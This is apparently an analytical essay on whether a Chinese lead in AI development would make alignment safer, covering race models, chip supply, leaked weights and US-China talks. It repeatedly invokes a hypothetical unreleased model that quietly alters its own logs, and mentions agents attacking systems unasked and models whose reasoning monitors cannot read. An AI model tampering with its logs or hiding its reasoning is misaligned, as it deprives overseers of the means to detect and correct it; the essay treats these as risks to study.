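When Patel asked what would make the team at DeepSeek shut a system down, Shih gave the example of AI-generated content about Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the party suppresses, spreading faster than censors could contain it. A model that refused to discuss Falun Gong and quietly altered its own logs would give such a team no reason to act. Cutting the public off from a service, as a censor would, may also be the wrong response, because the dangerous system might be one that the company had not yet released and was using for its own research.

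The fear Shih describes is mainly of people using AI against the party. It could lead the party to carefully limit who may use a powerful system, and even to want a more powerful one to watch everybody else. Neither response would make the system itself more reliable.

There are two decent replies. The first is that a team with the authority to shut down a service is a start, and teaching it to look for new warning signs should be easier than creating such a team in an emergency. Shih also expects the party to insist on human checks even when a model seems well trained, which would slow its use. The second reply is that an AI nobody can control is itself a rival for power. If the leaders came to see it that way, they would have the same motive to control it that they now have to control dissidents. But they would have to recognise the danger from evidence much less obvious than a banned slogan.

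### Mistakes with no rival to expose them

SoerenMind lists controlling COVID among the major projects China has carried out successfully. Patel used the same policy as an example of the party's incompetence, recalling that workers scrubbed airport runways and that the restrictions lasted far too long. Both have a point, since the state organised an enormous effort and then had trouble stopping it.

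Shih blames this partly on the party's instinct to protect its power, and the way Xi makes decisions adds to the problem. Many decisions now go through small groups that Xi leads, where nearly everyone else has a lower rank. An official who seems to be stalling risks being purged. If such a group wrongly decided that an alignment method worked, its members would have little reason to object, and with only one national project, no domestic competitor would be eager to find the flaw. The June blogger, though sympathetic to the case for China, was reminded of Chernobyl and expected that an official who found a problem might ignore it or fix it superficially to avoid being labelled a troublemaker.

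Rival companies are not ideal inspectors either. They can test each other's released products, but they usually can't examine a model another company has not released, and competition between them is why everyone is in a hurry. A state could in principle do better by keeping two or three separate teams, setting one pace for all of them and paying each to break the others' models. Advice can also reach China's top leaders. Shih told Patel that experts have many channels to senior officials, and that people who have lectured to the Politburo describe the questions afterwards as unscripted. But a warning from a second team would have to arrive before Xi had taken a position, because on Shih's account no one present would argue after that.

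## The case that the race matters more than who leads it

Warning Xi or an American executive in time helps only if somebody knows how to fix the system. Some writers think nobody will know how by then. If they are right, a developer that rushes to build a superintelligence will lose control of it, whether the developer is in Beijing or San Francisco. More time might change the outcome, but a race reduces the time available.

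Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hurried American developer would have a 6% chance of keeping control of its AI and a hurried Chinese developer a 4% chance. Changing which one wins would change the chance by two percentage points. If slowing both down raised their chances to 40%, the gain would be at least 34 points. The race could therefore matter more than who leads it even if one country is more careful than the other.

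Someone who thinks the race matters more than who leads it may still fear a Chinese lead, because it would probably come with a close race. If the race were equally close whichever country led, they would have little reason to prefer either one.

### Three dangers of racing

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence would put the United States at risk of losing the race, starting a war and losing control of AI.

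At most one country can win a race to superintelligence, and it might not be the United States. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is currently trying to win, at least in public, and warn that American talk of a race could push it to try. A policy meant to prevent a Chinese lead might therefore help cause one.

Other evidence about China's intentions is less reassuring. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) cites a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting, which showed that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is devoted to building AGI. Martin Chorzempa, an economist at the Peterson Institute, told Thompson that Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers who can rely on American work on alignment and security. If they took the lead, they would have nobody ahead of them to rely on.

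A race could lead to war in several ways. Governments short of time may hand more military decisions, possibly even nuclear ones, to machines. They can't count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so two rivals might each expect to win a war. And a government that saw its rival's AI rapidly improving itself might attack the data centres before it was too late. Rendall and colleagues admit that politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that neither nuclear power would attack the other lightly. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. Even the fear of war would hinder alignment work, since a government expecting an attack is unlikely to let a company spend a month investigating altered logs.

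A race raises the risk of losing control of AGI because building it without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. Racing also takes time, people and computing power away from safety research, encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the two countries to work together. Developers will disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious may decide the outcome for everyone. If five developers each had a one-in-ten chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, and their mistakes were independent, the chance that at least one would go ahead would be 41%, whichever developer was in front.

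Aschenbrenner replies that a country with a large lead can use it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues think that safety research can help even without a lead, because no country gains if its rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing an alignment method would work less well if the method were slow to apply, because a developer that spent three months on alignment might fall behind its rivals, which isn't a risk when a country puts locks on its warheads.

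### Tegmark's suicide race

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, had made a blunter version of the argument two years earlier. *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024) attacked the "entente" strategy, under which a coalition of democracies would race ahead in AI, achieve military superiority and offer to share the benefits with countries that supported it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had recommended this strategy.

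Tegmark called the race to AGI a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes, unlike an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser. His reason was that he thought people were closer to building AGI than to controlling it. He argued that most alignment work trained models not to say bad things, rather than not to want bad things.

Tegmark proposed that each country push ahead with "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps with specific goals, and allow every such tool that meets national safety standards. Regulators would treat AGI like an unapproved drug, and its developer would have to quantify the risk of it escaping control. For comparison, Tegmark put the permitted risk of a nuclear meltdown at below 0.0001% a year. The United States and China would adopt such rules out of self-interest, without waiting for a treaty, and could then press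 other countries to follow.

This plan works only if both governments believe that AGI is uncontrollable. A government that thought its own developers had learned to control it would see the other's caution as an opportunity. Tegmark's premise is also open to doubt. One reader objected that only two of his examples of deceptive AI were real evidence that AI would deceive people. In a 2023 review quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Rose Hadshar found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI threatens humanity's existence or that it doesn't. If alignment takes only a modest effort, as Greenblatt's estimate suggests, it matters a good deal which country's labs would make that effort.

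### Decisive strategic advantage

The argument for racing usually assumes that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overpower every rival. According to Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that if America loses AI to China, "it's all over".

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets two conditions for such an advantage. Military capability would have to leap forward very suddenly, because rivals could otherwise keep up or intervene. The new system would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, so that a rival could no longer credibly threaten to strike back.

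According to this argument, anyone who accepts these conditions should fear a race. AI that improves that quickly may outpace the methods for controlling it, and developers would have very little time to invent new ones. A system able to defeat every army would also be the worst one to lose control of.

Their argument creates a problem for the plan to win a long lead and use it for safety work. If China believed that an American project would soon leave it defenceless, it might attack the project. China would have less reason to attack if it thought it could still win, but then the race would be too close for the United States to pause. The same would apply in reverse if China were ahead.

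Sheehan told Thompson that the prisoner's dilemma between the two countries is real, but he doubts the idea of a decisive advantage. Specialists in nuclear security, he said, "have a very hard time getting behind that idea". Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from a superintelligence. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter.

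If these doubts are justified, coming second would be bad but survivable, so governments would have less military reason to gamble on an unaligned system. But companies would still race for customers and investment.

### Can rivals afford to hold back?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and both end up worse off. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is closer to a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. They illustrate it with these payoffs:

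| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The US holds back | 10 for each | 0 for the US, 2 for China |
| The US races | 2 for the US, 0 for China | 1 for each |

On these numbers, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. But the result depends on how bad a lone win would be. A government fairly confident of controlling its superintelligence might value a lone win at 9, and would then hold back only if it thought its rival was more likely than not to hold back too. If it valued a lone win above 10, it would be in a prisoner's dilemma.

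Katzke and Futerman also describe a scenario in which the United States is 90% sure it could control a superintelligence and sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If the United States considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, it will build a superintelligence, because the 10% risk of losing control is smaller than the 20% risk of a Chinese victory. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project below 10% would reverse that decision. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

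Such an agreement requires inspections. Katzke and Futerman expect that inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. That is more plausible for a secret government programme than for the companies of 2026, which sell models and use them to build the next ones. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run.

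### A calculation in favour of racing

The best-known attempt to quantify the choice between racing and not racing, however, favoured racing. niplav's *An AI race with China can be better than not racing* (2024) is a Monte Carlo analysis, in which a computer draws each uncertain quantity from a range many times and averages the results. niplav, who posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, had expected it to favour not racing.

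The model compares a race with a world in which the United States leaves advanced AI to China. It also includes an international consortium that builds AI without time pressure. Extinction is worth 0 and the consortium's future, if it avoids catastrophe, is worth 1. The averages of niplav's main inputs are:

| Who builds it | Chance of catastrophe | Value if there is no catastrophe | Expected value |
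|---|---|---|---|
| The US, after a race | 10% | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| China, after a race | 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| China, with the US out | 15% | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| The consortium | 2% | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The simulated race is worth 0.75 on average, slightly more than the 0.72 for leaving the field to China. Nearly all of that difference comes from values. The inputs imply that the United States wins about 53% of the races, so the average chance of catastrophe, the part relevant to alignment, is almost the same with a race (14.7%) as without one (15%).

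The United States wins so few races because niplav drew the two countries' arrival dates separately, from very wide ranges whose centres were only a year apart. A commenter suggested placing China one year behind the United States, with a standard deviation of a year, and niplav agreed that this was better. The change makes racing look better, because the United States would win about 84% of races and the chance of catastrophe with a race would fall to 11.6%.

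The result depends on assuming that a hurried American developer is safer than an unhurried Chinese one. niplav thought the alignment problem had attracted less interest in China, and suspected that success depends more on how hard the problem is than on how much effort people make. A commenter replied that niplav was assuming the conclusion, since races are dangerous because they reward developers who make less effort. If a hurried winner of either nationality carried a 20% risk, an unhurried China would have to reduce it only to about 17% for dropping out to be the better choice in the original model. If both hurried winners instead carried niplav's own estimate of about 55%, a reduction of less than two percentage points would be enough.

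Few people recommend the alternative that niplav tested. Commenters pointed out that most supporters of a pause would lift it if China refused to join. niplav found that campaigning for the consortium beats racing if the campaign has a 20% chance of success, but not if it has a 10% chance. With the model's inputs, the break-even point is about 12%, or about 38% with the corrected dates. niplav also regretted leaving out how each country would respond to the other's choices. A government can keep competing while it negotiates, so the model offers little evidence about slowing down together.

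### The talks of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Amodei, whose strategy Tegmark had criticized, called for slower progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons: AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to. Amodei thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

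Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Amodei also wanted companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones if they could verify it. "Pacing" would not stop companies from training models, and Amodei wanted to preserve the American lead. The leaders of OpenAI and other companies also made commitments, which experts discussed in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026).

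Beijing dismissed the proposal as fearmongering. Whatever its leaders thought of the danger, a country that is behind has an obvious reason to distrust a slowdown designed to keep its rival ahead.

Later that month, Trump and Xi nevertheless agreed to start a Super Intelligence Dialogue and open a channel for AI incidents. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said they had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

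Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after the party journal *Qiushi* warned that AI could threaten human survival. Xi called for more coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The two leaders' public positions were far apart that day, as the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) shows.

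On 20 November, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) found little more detail in China's short record of the meeting. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

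By the end of November, the two governments had agreed to talk and to tell each other about incidents, but they had not announced a limit on training, a shared test for dangerous models or an inspection system. The military understanding could make an accidental war less likely, but it would not cover an unreleased research model that altered its own logs. The incident channel might cover such a model, if the government concerned knew about the altered logs and chose to report them. New American restrictions on AI chips were meanwhile straining relations, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

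### Would a Chinese lead make a slowdown easier?

An essay in Lawfare compares the two countries to runners at a starting line who can agree to cancel the race. A runner who expects to win a huge prize will want to run, but if the two are evenly matched, both must take the possibility of losing seriously, and cancelling looks better. A narrow Chinese lead could make cancelling look better to Washington, which has so far negotiated while ahead. Xi's calls for coordination would also be more convincing if China had a lead to give up.

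The campaigners in the October 2025 thread expected the reverse, that a comfortable American lead would make the United States more willing to propose a ban and China more willing to accept one. In both arguments, the country that is behind is keen to stop. They differ over whether the leader is more willing to stop when it feels secure or threatened.

But the country behind may not want to stop if it expects to catch up. Thompson notes that China is well behind in computing power and data centres. If a Chinese company took the lead through one very good model, American companies would still have more chips and would probably expect to overtake it. They would then see a slowdown the way Beijing may have seen Amodei's proposal. Officials who share Bessent's view of a Chinese victory might prefer an emergency programme or sabotage to a slowdown.

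Inspection would be difficult whichever country led, but *Contain and verify* argues that what a country would need to win the race would also support cooperation. For instance, a winner would have to find and stop superintelligence projects everywhere to keep its lead, and the same methods could help enforce a treaty. This would be harder if China led with its own chips, because foreign governments could no longer estimate its computing power from their export records.

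A Chinese lead would probably alarm Washington more than any warning about alignment has. Washington could respond by offering to negotiate, but given American politics, a faster race seems more likely. In 2024, while the United States was ahead, a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

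## How China could come to lead, and by how much

The size and suddenness of a Chinese lead would help determine whether Washington responded with talks or an emergency programme. OscarD expects a narrow lead because China starts from behind. That is a reasonable guess about the first months after China overtook the United States, but it has little bearing on a lead that China had spent ten years building.

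### What holds China back

The main obstacle to a Chinese lead is chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned an even smaller share, just over 5% at the end of 2025, less than each of the largest American cloud companies owned.

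Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, makes fewer and weaker chips than Nvidia. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiply the two shortfalls and find that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much total computing power. They think it is unlikely to catch up by 2030. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July, Chinese engineers described Huawei's chips as about two generations behind. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, add that Chinese labs still train their best models mostly on Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, which they access through partners abroad. According to Wing's *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, an investment firm's analysis, the United States has restricted this access since 31 May by requiring a licence for sales to any buyer with a Chinese parent company, wherever the buyer is.

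China's own hardware is nevertheless improving. In June the delivery company Meituan released a 1.6-trillion-parameter model trained entirely on more than 50,000 Chinese chips (Trivium China, 2026). A hall in Zhengzhou now houses 100,000 Chinese-made processors. *GT Economic Investigates* (Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the hall could meet 5 to 10% of China's demand for AI output if used for nothing else. China would therefore need ten to twenty such halls to serve its present users, and more to train new models.

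Electricity is China's clearest advantage. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*, argue that the country's huge expansion of its power supply could help it narrow the gap with the US. But electricity is useful only with good chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has up to 286 megawatts for AI, yet Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that it has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. They expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

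American companies also have more money. Astral Codex Ten observed in 2025 that they were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and that nothing in China compared. Wing values the specialised Chinese labs at about $160 billion together. Graylin says these labs earn little from chatbots at home, so their growth comes increasingly from foreign customers. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, and its valuation is based on expected state support.

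A shortage of talent looks like a smaller problem, judging by the dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3. When the model appeared in July, American officials accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Moonshot denied it. China's Commerce Ministry also rejected the charge and called distillation widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought Fable 5 had come out too late to have had much effect on Kimi K3. Dean Ball of OpenAI, a competitor of Moonshot, also doubted that distillation could explain the model's performance, Lawfare reported. If Lambert and Ball are right, Chinese engineers can get close to the frontier largely through their own work, though they lose some time adapting models to Chinese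 chips.

A rule of thumb from Astral Codex Ten is that a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth about one to two years. The split of 72% to 10% would then put the United States ten to twenty-one months ahead. The best public models are only about three months apart, so either American labs have much better models that they haven't released, or Chinese labs are making up most of the difference in other ways. Some of those ways, such as learning from a better model, work only for a lab that is behind. A Chinese lab that took the lead would lose them and would still have fewer chips than its American competitors. This is the best reason to expect any Chinese lead over the next few years to be narrow.

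### An American pause

China could take the lead soonest if American companies paused AI development. If Chinese labs kept up their present pace, a year-long American pause would leave them about nine months ahead. The lead would probably be smaller, since Chinese labs would have no new American models to learn from. American companies would keep their chips and could restart at any time, so China would lead only as long as the US government tolerated it.

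An American pause of a few months would give Beijing little time to merge China's AI developers. The new leader would have more alignment research to draw on than if it had taken the lead any other way, because American researchers would presumably work on alignment during the pause and want whoever was still building advanced AI to use their results.

The American government of 2026 is unlikely to choose a pause. Lee (2026) recounts in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China, and repeated after the September summit that the United States would outpace China. A later government might try a pause, but it would face heavy pressure to end it as soon as a Chinese lab caught up.

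### Catching up in chips

China could gain a much larger lead by making as many good chips as the United States can buy, but this would take years. If Huawei's output started at a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's and doubled relative to it every year, it would match Nvidia's in 2031 and reach three times Nvidia's about a year and a half later. By the same rule of thumb, three times the computing power would give China a lead of roughly six to eleven months, and the lead would keep growing as long as the chip advantage did.

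The available forecasts point to a similar date. Chinese contacts told Graylin that the country was about five years from having its own usable machines for extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest features on chips. The blogger behind Astral Codex Ten expects China to end its chip shortage in the 2030s. A crisis over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, would not obviously bring the date forward, since Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply shocks.

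By the 2030s the Chinese government would have had plenty of time to centralise frontier AI work. Central and local governments are already seeking shares in start-ups, and far fewer companies showed their own models in Shanghai in 2026 than a year earlier. The United States would have years of warning, and could spend more, tighten its controls or negotiate while still ahead. The leading Chinese developer could draw on everything researchers had published by then, and could have trained a large safety workforce of its own.

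So a Chinese lead gained this way could be wide and unhurried, but it would come too late to matter if someone builds very capable AI before about 2030.

### A more efficient method

A Chinese lab might instead discover a way to train models with far less computing power. If the lab had a tenth of an American rival's chips and the method made each chip twenty times as useful, the lab would have the equivalent of twice the rival's computing power. That would give it a lead of four to seven months.

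If China took the lead through a secret method, its lead would last until American companies learned the method and trained a new model with it. They would apply it to ten times as many chips and regain the lead. Astral Codex Ten says that advances in either country usually reach the other quickly, through publication or theft.

A breakthrough of this kind could come without warning and from a small company, so the state would probably not have centralised development beforehand, though it might take charge of the company afterwards. The company could read all the published alignment research, but some of it might not apply to the new method. For example, if the method produced a model that reasoned in a form people couldn't read, techniques for monitoring written reasoning would be of little use.

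### Stolen weights

If China stole the weights of the best American model, it would only catch up. The American company would still have the original, probably a better model in training, and more chips to run both. China would take the lead only if it then moved faster, as Aschenbrenner feared it might, and any lead would probably be short.

The Chinese state would be the most likely to steal an American model, and it would probably keep the model under its own control even if Chinese companies went on competing. If the US government found out, it might retaliate with sabotage, and American labs would become more secretive, which would slow the spread of safety research as well.

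The stolen weights would include whatever good behaviour the company had managed to train into the model, but not the safety team's knowledge of what was still wrong with it. If the stolen model was the one that altered its logs, its new owners would be hurrying to use it and would have to discover that for themselves.

### Robots and factories

China could also win commercially while staying behind at the frontier. Astral Codex Ten describes a Chinese plan to accept models one or two years behind the American ones and put them to use faster in factories, drones and robots. More than 200 robotics companies exhibited in Shanghai. China also has data that American developers lack. One health company said it had free access to records covering about 300 million patients a year.

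The robots are still at an early stage. Unitree, one of the best-known makers, produced between 5,000 and 10,000 full humanoids in 2025 and still does about 80% of its assembly by hand. Graylin thinks China's hardware advantage is real and lasting, but that the industry is held back by software and training, which depend on computing power.

Even a lead of several years in robotics would not give a Chinese lab the most capable AI. The first system that people could not stop would probably still be American, so a robotics lead alone would hardly affect the chances of solving alignment. Centralisation would be unlikely with more than 200 companies competing, and the US government would probably respond with trade barriers. A robotics lead would matter more if profits from industry paid for enough chips for China to catch up in AI, but that would be the slower route to a larger lead.

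### When AI speeds up AI research

A small lead could matter more during recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI, as in the intelligence explosion that Aschenbrenner expected. Suppose two developers are three months apart, and reaching a certain level of capability doubles the speed of research. By the time the follower reaches that level, the leader has made another six months' progress by the old standard. The gap in capability has doubled, although the follower is still three months behind because it now works at double speed too. If research keeps accelerating, a three-month lead might eventually mean that the leader has a system people can't switch off while the follower's system can still be switched off.

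For the lead to grow in months as well, the leader needs an advantage that the follower can't copy. The most likely one is the number of AIs it can run to do research, which depends on chips. The United States has about seven times China's computing power, so it could run about seven times as many copies of a similar model. A Chinese lab that was a month ahead might therefore lose its lead just when AI began to speed up research. If China had already caught up in chips, that speedup could make a modest Chinese lead last.

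There is little evidence about what Chinese labs expect. Astral Codex Ten argued in 2025 that the Chinese, apart from DeepSeek's founder, did not really believe in recursive self-improvement, since they would otherwise be more worried about being a year or two behind. In 2026 Graylin found that Chinese labs generally defined AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treated it as one long-term goal among several. Such an AI could also do AI research, so a lab could start recursive self-improvement without having planned to. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports that recursive self-improvement came up at a safety forum held alongside the Shanghai conference. The speakers included Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. This suggests interest, but it does not show whether any Chinese company is trying to automate its own research.

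### Giving the weights away

Chinese labs publish the weights of many of their best models, which makes a lead hard to keep. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they are public. If Moonshot published a model better than any American one, American companies could run it the same day and start training their own models on its answers. They would still have to work out how Moonshot had made it, so Moonshot would keep some advantage in building the next one.

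Publishing a model also makes a lead harder to use for safety. Safety researchers anywhere could examine the model and might find a fault that Moonshot had missed, but Moonshot could not recall the copies. It could delay its next model, but others could meanwhile keep improving the released one.

A Chinese lab that took the lead might not release its model weights so freely. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models?* lists what Chinese companies gain from openness, including goodwill, investment and talent, and adds that a shortage of chips makes it hard to serve users while training the next model. Scientific American reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own machines. A lab with plenty of chips and the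 best model in the world would have more to gain by charging for access. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, wrote on 1 October that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain free to download.

Two weeks later the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban exports of the core technology behind large models trained on sensitive national data, and behind AI agents that serve defence or central government functions, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It would restrict other technologies without banning them. Chinese companies could still sell foreigners access to their models over the internet. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would go through a simpler licensing process, according to AsiaOne's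 *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Public consultation ran until 15 November, but exporters had to register some transfers from the day of the announcement.

Concordia AI asked in a brief on 30 September whether it was safe for China to open-source its best models. In its brief of 29 October, it described the new controls as "not the end of open weight". The Straits Times opinion column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) similarly argues that Beijing is showing it can cut off the supply of open models, but is not doing so.

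That power would matter most if a Chinese lab made a breakthrough. Beijing could stop the lab from releasing the weights but let it sell access abroad, much as the leading American labs already do with their best models. American companies would then take longer to catch up, and outside researchers would lose their best chance to inspect the model. Chinese labs' current openness is therefore weak evidence that a Chinese lead would be short.

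### Which routes make the lead narrow

The table gives rough judgements for each route.

| Route | Likely lead in frontier AI | Centralised by then? | American reaction | Alignment work inherited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American pause | Months, while the pause lasts | Probably not | Start again | The most, if Americans share it |
| Chips | Possibly a year or more | Probably | Years of preparation | Everything published, plus China's own |
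| Efficient method | Months, until rivals copy it | Probably not | Copy it and use more chips | Published work, which may fit badly |
| Stolen weights | None, or a few months | The stolen model, probably | Sabotage and secrecy | Trained behaviour but little know-how |
| Robotics | None | Probably not | Trade barriers | Published work |

OscarD's premise that a Chinese lead would be narrow holds if China gets ahead through an American pause, a more efficient method or stolen weights, which are the ways it could take the lead before 2030. The premise fails if China gets ahead through chips, which would take longer. Someone who expects very capable AI within about four years should therefore assume that a Chinese lead would be narrow, but someone who expects it in the late 2030s should not.

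OscarD also expects that the state would probably have centralised AI development by the time China led. This fits poorly with the expectation of a narrow lead. A sudden lead would be narrow but leave little time to centralise, while a lead built on chips would leave enough time but could be wide. The main exception is theft by the state, which might put a rushed government project in charge of a model its staff did not understand.

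## Whether fewer domestic rivals would mean more safety work

How much safety would gain from central control depends on whether the rival hurrying the leader is another Chinese company or an American one.

Several researchers have built simple mathematical models of such races. The models help show when a merger would relieve the pressure on the leader, but they can't predict what a real company would do.

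### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. If the company with the altered logs spent a month investigating them, it would have a higher *s* and a lower score.

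A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards that team. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe AI would be as bad as a disaster. Bessent's reported remark that "it's all over" if America loses AI to China suggests an enmity close to 1.

In the model, teams settle on levels of safety at which no team can gain by changing only its own level. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas for teams whose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

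| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

In all these cases, the risk rises with enmity, and it usually rises with the number of teams. Armstrong and colleagues found one exception, in which extra teams can make the race slightly safer. It occurs when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With capabilities spread between 0 and 4 and an enmity of 0.5, for example, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

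The race is safest when no team knows how capable anyone is, because a team that knows a rival is just behind has a stronger reason to cut precautions than one that doesn't know its position. But secrecy makes it harder for rivals to trust each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that could both slow down but can't see each other's unreleased systems. The longer a company can hide a new system, the further ahead it can get before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to abandon the slower pace.

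A single authority in Beijing could inspect unreleased models at every Chinese lab, which would make it easier to maintain a slower pace within China. It would still have to guess what unreleased models the American labs had.

### How much safety a leader can afford

The case where every team knows the others' capabilities is the most relevant here, because AI companies can follow much of each other's progress through public models and benchmarks. Suppose there are two teams and the leader's capability exceeds the follower's by *D*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a level just below *s* − *D*, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − *D*.

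If the follower lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, and this success is worth 1 − *e* to the follower. Its expected payoff is therefore *s*(1 − *e*). The follower gains by undercutting the leader if

*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which is the same as *s* > *D*/*e*.

A leader that chose a safety level above *D*/*e* would therefore lose to a less careful rival. Its maximum is *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D* is larger than *e*, which is also the paper's result. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, for example, the maximum is 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

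Only the follower's enmity matters here. If the follower cuts its precautions, the leader can win by cutting its own and still be safer than the follower by *D*. The leader always prefers that to losing, even if it has no enmity toward its rival.

If China and the United States swapped places, an equally long Chinese lead would be more dangerous in this model only if Americans feared a Chinese victory more than the Chinese feared an American one. The model calls this fear enmity. With a lead of 0.2, a leader could maintain a safety level of 0.4 against a follower with an enmity of 0.5, but only 0.25 against one with an enmity of 0.8.

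Some evidence suggests that people behave like the follower in this model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. They also took their opponent's earlier choices into account. This supports the idea that a narrow lead puts pressure on safety, although the participants had far less to lose than a company does.

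The formula is least believable when two teams are level (*D* = 0), because it then predicts that with any enmity at all, neither team takes any precautions. Anthropic and OpenAI were level in October 2026, yet both had made new safety commitments the month before. Companies also worry about customers, employees and courts, and a faulty product can cost them money long before it causes a catastrophe. The model is therefore a better guide to the direction of competitive pressure than to its strength.

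### A Chinese leader with two rivals

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that every team had the same enmity toward its rivals, but a Chinese company would probably mind losing to another Chinese company less than an American one would mind losing to China. The formula can be extended to cover this difference. Each rival limits how much safety work the leader can do, and the leader has to stay within the lower limit.

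Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Chinese lab leads a domestic rival by 0.05 and the rival's enmity is 0.2. The rival then limits the leader's safety to 0.05/0.2, or 0.25. The nearest American lab has an enmity of 0.8. The table shows what happens if the two Chinese labs merge, which leaves only the American limit.

| How far behind the American lab is | Limit set by the American lab | Leader's safety before the merger | Leader's safety after the merger |
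|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
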